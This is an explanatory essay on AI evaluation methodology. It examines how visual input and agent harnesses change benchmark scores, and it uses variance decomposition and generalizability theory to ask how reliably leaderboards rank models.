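Leaving out the visual category barely affects GPT-6.2 Astra's score but adds almost 13 points to Gemini 4 Hydrogen's. It also reverses the order of the bottom three models. Their new scores are too close to rank them, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen no longer looks clearly worse than the other two. Some questions in the remaining categories also use pictures, so a stricter tester would remove those too.

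The design of many models gives some support to treating vision as equipment. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) describes a common design in which a vision encoder turns the picture into tokens, an adapter translates these into a form the language model can use, and the language model does the rest of the processing. An engineer can replace the encoder like a pair of glasses. But an encoder is a trained network that picks out the features of a picture, which a brain also does when it sees. Hendrycks and colleagues count visual processing as a tenth of general intelligence, even though they exclude the quality of a system's sensors.

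A tester can measure how much vision affects a score without deciding whether vision is part of the agent. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with visual puzzles in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. In one set, called ACRE, the solver sees six pictures of objects and a board that may light up, and must predict what the board will do with other objects. An early model, LLaVA-1.5, solved 22% of the puzzles. When it first described each picture in words and then reasoned with the descriptions as well, it solved 34.5%. When a stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote the descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 solved 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o by itself. GPT-4o described each picture separately, so its descriptions couldn't reveal a rule that can be found only by comparing pictures.

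Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness was seeing rather than reasoning. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, complicate this conclusion. They gave models mathematics problems either as text or as a picture of the same text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved 50.9% of the problems from text and 39.9% from pictures. Yet it could read the pictures well, and when it first transcribed them and then worked from its own transcription, it solved 52.9%. Lau and colleagues divide the loss into two parts:

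text − picture = (text − transcription) + (transcription − picture)

50.9 − 39.9 = (50.9 − 52.9) + (52.9 − 39.9)

11.0 = −2.0 + 13.0

Misreading therefore didn't lower the model's overall score. The score fell 13 points because the model reasoned less well from a picture than from the words it had read off the same picture. The gap is smaller in newer models but hasn't disappeared. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 82.0% of a set of graduate-level science questions from text and 77.8% from pictures.

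Lau and colleagues also report that another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, could correctly transcribe 92% of the problems it got wrong from pictures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model got 144 of the 500 problems wrong from pictures but would have got about 122 wrong from text as well.

LLaVA-1.5's improvement from 22% to 34.5% may have little to do with seeing the pictures more clearly, because writing descriptions also turned the pictures into words. The further rise to 82.5% is much better evidence about vision, because LLaVA-1.5 worked from written descriptions both times and only their author changed.

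The 13 points that Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost are an interaction effect. The model reads pictures well and reasons fairly well from text, but does worse when it has to reason directly from a picture. The score of 39.9% is the right one for judging whether it can solve problems in photographs of homework. But that score would underrate how much mathematics the model can do, as the first string test underrated the gibbons, so the text score is the better measure of its mathematical ability.

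### Changing the interface and keeping the problem

Beck, Wang and Lau each kept a problem the same, changed how an agent received it or responded to it, and compared the results. This works only if the new interface doesn't solve part of the problem for the agent. If Beck had raised only the string attached to the food, the gibbons could have succeeded without choosing which string to pull.

A tester who changes how a problem is presented also has to avoid changing anything else. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compares models' answers to problems given as graphs or as text. For problems about mathematical functions, the text version uses ordinary notation instead of program code. If models handle code better than prose, a tester who used code could mistake that advantage for an advantage of text over graphs.

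*TokenSwap* (2026) replaces words in a question with pictures of what they mean. Accuracy falls by 13.5 points with one picture and by around 20 with more. Pictures also make the input longer, so the researchers added blank white pictures to the original text. This changed accuracy by no more than one point, so length alone can't explain the fall.

If an agent that failed a test does better with a new interface, that is good evidence that the old interface kept it from showing an ability it had. If it still fails, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because another interface might work. The evidence gets stronger if the agent keeps failing with more interfaces that differ in relevant ways.

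Changing the interface can remove part of what a task tests. If a model receives a written list of the coffee mugs that states whether each is steaming, it still has to count them, but somebody else has already found the mugs and looked for the steam. One Butter-Bench task is meant to test whether the model notices that the customer's chair is empty, so a message saying this would give away the answer. Both tasks require some form of sight, although a camera would work as well as an eye.

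Other problems need a particular kind of body. To recover from a slip on a wet floor, an agent has to feel its weight shift and move its legs in time. A tester could describe the slip and ask what to do, but a correct answer would show that the agent knows about balance, not that it can keep its balance. Instead, the tester can give different agents the same body, as Sharrock and colleagues did, or try each controller in many bodies, as Rückert and Neumann did with simulated pendulums. An agent that has never controlled a body may also need time to practise, or the test will partly measure how familiar the body is.

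## How much of a test score belongs to the model and how much to its set-up?

A language model can only produce text, so to repair a program or book a flight it needs surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold. When an agent fails, the model may have chosen the wrong action, or the harness may have kept it from carrying out the right one. The gibbons' hands posed the same problem for testers, but harnesses are much easier to swap, and in 2026 several groups ran the same models in many of them.

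### One cycle of an agent's work

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, a study from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, break down what a harness does each time it calls the model. Suppose an agent has to fix a program that prints the wrong date. One cycle might go like this:

1. The harness collects what the environment has returned, such as 3,000 lines of test results, and cuts it down to something the model can use.
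2. It assembles the context, which includes the task, descriptions of the available tools and as much of the history as fits.
3. The model reads the context and writes a proposal, for example to change line 40 of a file.
4. The harness interprets the proposal, checks that the agent is allowed to do this, and makes the change.
5. It records the result, along with any notes or files that later cycles will need.
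6. It calls the model again, retries a failed step or ends the run.

The model does only the third step, and it remembers nothing from earlier cycles except what the harness gives it. Small design choices in the other steps can therefore decide whether a run succeeds. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a tool call with a stray comma. A strict harness counts this as a failed call, while a lenient one repairs it and continues.

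### The same model in different harnesses

On SWE-bench Pro, a test of long software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in SEAL. Changing the harness therefore raised one model's score by 9.5 points, almost twice the 4.9-point gap between the best model and the sixth. The figures come from a leaderboard run by the company Morph, and the two harnesses differ in so many ways that nobody can tell from the scores which difference mattered. On the related test SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI puts the effect of switching harnesses at up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

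Other comparisons found much smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the harness changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. That difference would not affect Legg and Hutter's score, but it is very large by Bennett's standard.

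Vats and Golev also found that each harness had its own typical way of failing, which was the same for both models. In OpenCode, for example, agents tended to sit in idle loops until time ran out.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. Nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, although no other model's score changed by more than 7 points between those two. Models with higher average scores generally varied less. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses, so a tester who used only one of the seven would probably have named the same winner.

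*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found even more agreement. It ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 on 36 research and engineering tasks in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in each developer's own harness. The three models ranked in the same order in every set-up. When only the best of three attempts at each task counted, no model's score differed by more than 0.035 between set-ups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

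### Main effects and interactions

The order is less stable in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026). Li, Zhou and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, with each model on its developer's servers so that differences between providers would not affect the results. The table gives the percentage of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each model-harness pair solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Average |
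|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 40.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | 39.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |

Statisticians divide a table like this into parts. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of medical agents, write the score of model m in harness h as

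score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the overall average score. The main effect of the model, αₘ, is that model's average score minus μ, and βₕ is the equivalent for the harness. The interaction effect, γₘₕ, is the pair's average score minus the sum of μ, αₘ and βₕ, and ε is the variation between repeated runs.

GPT-6 Astra's average in the table is 13.1 points above Claude Opus 5's. If model and harness did not interact and scores did not vary by chance, it would lead by that much in every harness. It actually leads by 30.2 points in PI, 17.1 points above what the main effects predict, and trails by 7.9 in OpenHands, 21.0 points below. Chance explains some of this, since each task counts only once, but 21 points is about 13 of the 63 tasks.

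A main effect supports measuring models separately because it carries over when the model moves to a new harness. The three stronger models beat the two weaker ones in all four harnesses, so someone who had seen only the OpenHands results could have predicted the same in PI. An interaction effect is specific to one pairing of model and harness, as Otto's extra points were specific to him and his notebook, so a tester normally has to run that pairing to discover it. The larger the interactions are compared with the difference between two models, the less their results in one harness help predict how they will compare in another.

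Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed data from a public leaderboard and found that harnesses have main effects as well as effects that depend on the model. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, switching from a general harness to a specialised one consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, which combines web search with reasoning, a similar switch helped some models and hurt others.

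Li and colleagues read the agents' records to find out where the interactions come from. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck on a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra avoids much of this danger because it sets its own time limits on most commands. OpenHands ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failed action. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert.

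Each of these explanations combines a fact about a model with a fact about a harness. A tester who knew both facts could predict part of the interaction without running the two together, as with the programs and chips that used different amounts of energy. But researchers usually discover which habits matter only after something has gone wrong.

### When neither part is to blame

The Shanghai study tested four models in each of four harnesses on four sets of tasks, and three of those models in the same harnesses on two more sets that include images. The agents attempted each task four times. On 45 software repairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 36.1% to 30.6% in the Codex CLI harness but lost 32.2% to 62.8% in OpenCode.

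The best harness for a model can also depend on the task. Codex CLI was MiniMax M3's worst harness for the software repairs. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, it was the best harness for all four models, but it helped some much more than others. MiniMax M3 scored 87.0% in Codex CLI and at most 24.0% in any other harness, while Qwen3.6 scored 36.3% in Codex CLI and at most 21.0% in any other.

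Zhang and colleagues distinguish between agents that crash or submit something the grader can't use and agents that finish properly without completing the task. On ClawMark, a set of office jobs lasting several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 finished all 400 attempts properly in Codex CLI but scored only 12.0 out of 100, so the low score didn't come from crashes. In OpenCode, it finished 88% of its attempts properly and scored 70.4.

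Kimi K2.7's poor result in Codex CLI also can't be due to a general fault in either one. Kimi K2.7 did well in OpenCode, and Codex CLI worked well enough with MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.6, which scored 58.5 and 61.2 on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked one possible cause, that the model sometimes planned an action in its reasoning but then sent neither an action nor a message. This happened in 6.75% of the Codex CLI attempts, but those attempts scored only slightly lower than the rest, so the main cause is still unknown.

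### Why no percentage is the answer

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that, on long tasks and among models of similar ability, the harness often affects scores more than the model does. They tested three models on 100 software repairs in three harnesses they had built. The first was minimal, the second compressed the history and retried failed steps, and the third also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the first harness to the third raised scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while the scores of models in the same harness differed by at most 5.0 points.

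They report that the variance due to harnesses was 7.8 times the variance due to models. But both figures include the interaction between harness and model, as *MedicalHarness* proves, so dividing the total variance into separate parts is clearer. The main effect of the harness accounts for about 88% of the variance in their nine scores, and the main effect of the model for about 3%. The rest is interaction or chance.

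The same calculation on Li and colleagues' table gives almost the reverse, about 88% for the model and 2% for the harness. The two results don't conflict, because the studies compared different ranges of models and harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and built harnesses that ranged from crude to elaborate. Li and colleagues took finished harnesses that people use, and models of very different strength. If we remove the two weakest models from their table, the model's share falls from 88% to 48%, and the share of interaction and chance rises from 10% to 41%, even though the remaining scores are unchanged.

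A percentage like this applies to the particular models and harnesses tested. In *MedicalHarness*, which tested five open models with five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance. The harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in how well it did on questions that agents commonly answered. This fits the idea that a harness often affects whether a model shows an ability more than whether it has that ability.

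### How reliably a leaderboard ranks models

A more useful question is how well a ranking would hold up with different tasks and harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) answers it with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory suits an essay exam, where a pupil's mark depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner. A school that wants to compare pupils treats differences between pupils as signal and an examiner's liking for a particular pupil's style as noise.

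Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 attempts from 22 benchmarks. The main results below come from nine of those benchmarks, all taken from the leaderboard that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built to compare models in more than one harness (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2026). Before that leaderboard existed, researchers had tested four or more of its models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

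Each attempt either succeeds or fails. Hardy and colleagues model the log-odds of success, a scale on which a 50% chance is 0 and a 90% chance is about 2.2, as a sum of separate effects:

log-odds = constant + task + model + harness + (task × model) + (task × harness) + (model × harness)

Each effect has its own variance. The variance for models, σ²_M, is large if some models are much better than others across tasks and harnesses. The variance for the interaction between models and harnesses, σ²_MA, is large if each harness suits different models. (A stands for "agent scaffold", and I stands for "item", meaning a task.) Many combinations are missing from the leaderboard, so Hardy and colleagues estimate the variances with Bayesian methods, which quantify the resulting uncertainty.

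The reliability of a ranking of models is then

R = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/nᵢ + σ²_MA/nₐ + σ²_e/(nᵢnₐ))

where nᵢ is the number of tasks, nₐ is the number of harnesses, and σ²_e is the remaining variation. R runs from 0 to 1. It equals the squared correlation between the models' measured standing and the standing they would have across all tasks and harnesses of the same kind. The main effect of the harness doesn't appear, because a harness that helps every model equally leaves their order unchanged.

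Suppose that σ²_M is 1, σ²_MA is 0.5, and the number of tasks is unlimited. The terms divided by nᵢ vanish, which leaves

one harness: R = 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

four harnesses: R = 1 / (1 + 0.5/4) = 0.89

Adding tasks cannot raise the first figure, because each new task repeats the advantage that the single harness gives to some models. The same problem arises with a realistic number of attempts. If σ²_IM is 2, σ²_e is 3.29 (the value that Hardy and colleagues' statistical model fixes), and each model gets 200 attempts, then running 200 tasks in one harness gives a reliability of about 0.66, while running 50 tasks in each of four harnesses gives 0.85.

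A tester who wants to rank complete pairs of model and harness needs a different formula:

R = (σ²_M + σ²_A + σ²_MA) / (σ²_M + σ²_A + σ²_MA + (σ²_IM + σ²_IA + σ²_e)/nᵢ)

The interaction between model and harness now counts as signal, because a customer who buys the pair benefits from how well they work together. Every source of noise shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so reliability approaches 1.

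The nine benchmarks rank combinations of model and set-up very reliably, with reliability values from 0.935 to 0.994, but the values for ranking models alone range from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Hardy and colleagues also calculate how similarly two harnesses rank the models. Agreement ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. These figures are not really independent evidence. When nₐ is 1, the formula for agreement has the same denominator as the formula for ranking models, and its numerator is larger only by σ²_IM/nᵢ, which is small when there are many tasks. This is probably why the two ranges are nearly the same.

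The individual estimates are rough. For example, the 95% interval for the agreement on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, typically a specialised one and a general one, which may disagree more than two similar harnesses would. Reliability also falls when the models compared are close in ability, even if the test hasn't changed, for the same reason that removing the weak models from Li and colleagues' table reduced the model's share. Hardy and colleagues warn that a ranking can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

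They found that using more benchmarks helps more than using more tasks. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability of a model ranking is about 0.44 on a single benchmark and 0.75 when the tasks are spread over all nine. They then compared their estimates of the models' main effects with results on four outside benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, against 0.46 for a plain average of the nine scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the agreement is good evidence that some of a model's ability carries over from one set-up to another, which is necessary for measuring the model separately.

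### A harness that does the whole job

A leaderboard can also credit every model with work that none of them did. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own test, ComtradeBench, which has agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

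The harness retried failed requests, went through the pages, deleted duplicates and submitted the result, although these were the skills the test was meant to measure in the agent. The grader also checked the form of the answer and the agent's own report instead of the records, so a set of invented records got the same score as the correct one.

The researchers then left those steps to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Eight models that had looked alike now scored from 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) to 0.000 (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B). Both changes were necessary, because the models tied under either grader with the old harness, and the old grader scored their real differences wrongly. The zeros don't necessarily reflect poor decisions, since a weak model may have made sensible ones and then failed at the mechanical job of writing out all the records.

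Testers could spot this problem without comparing harnesses, but comparing models would not reveal it, since they all scored well. The audit proposes that a score is evidence about a model only if the model makes the decisions the test is meant to measure. A tester can check this in advance. If the harness makes those decisions, the tester should let the model make them or describe the result as a score for the whole system.

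### Standardise the harness, or score the pair?

Zhu and colleagues recommend that researchers who compare models put them all in one standard harness, with the same memory, the same tool format and a fixed environment. They compare this to a wind tunnel, which holds the air's speed, density and temperature constant so that engineers can measure what a wing contributes. They think commercial products should keep competing through their harnesses. With this method, researchers can find out which model does better in a given harness.

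The choice of standard harness can change which model ranks higher. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 would have beaten GPT-6 Astra by 8 points if testers had standardised on OpenHands, but lost by 30 if they had standardised on PI. A wind tunnel is useful to aircraft designers because a wing that does better in the tunnel usually does better in flight. For agents, the results on how well rankings carry over are mixed, so a single standard harness is safest for comparing models that are far apart in performance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a standard harness if testers disclose it. They also propose an alternative, which is to run several models in several harnesses and report how often the ranking changes.

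Scoring a model and harness together, as deployed, shows a buyer which product will do the job best. Gundlach and colleagues recommend this for predicting performance in ordinary use. Interactions between model and harness aren't a problem here, since the buyer only cares what the pair can do, and Hardy and colleagues' figures suggest that existing benchmarks rank pairs well. But the buyer can't assume that a developer's own harness is the best one for its model. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two sets of tasks but lost to OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4, while OpenAI's Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. The most expensive harness isn't always the best either. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks in PI at $4.66 each than in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94.

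A score for a model and harness together also becomes less useful once someone replaces either one. A company that upgrades its model but keeps its harness needs to know how much of the old ranking came from the model. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in several harnesses whenever the claim is about the models themselves.

To find the most that a model can do, for example to judge whether it could be dangerous, Gundlach and colleagues suggest running it in several harnesses and keeping the best result. Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code. The best result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later build a better harness. It is also a poor basis for ranking models, since a model may come first only because engineers have spent more time building harnesses for it.
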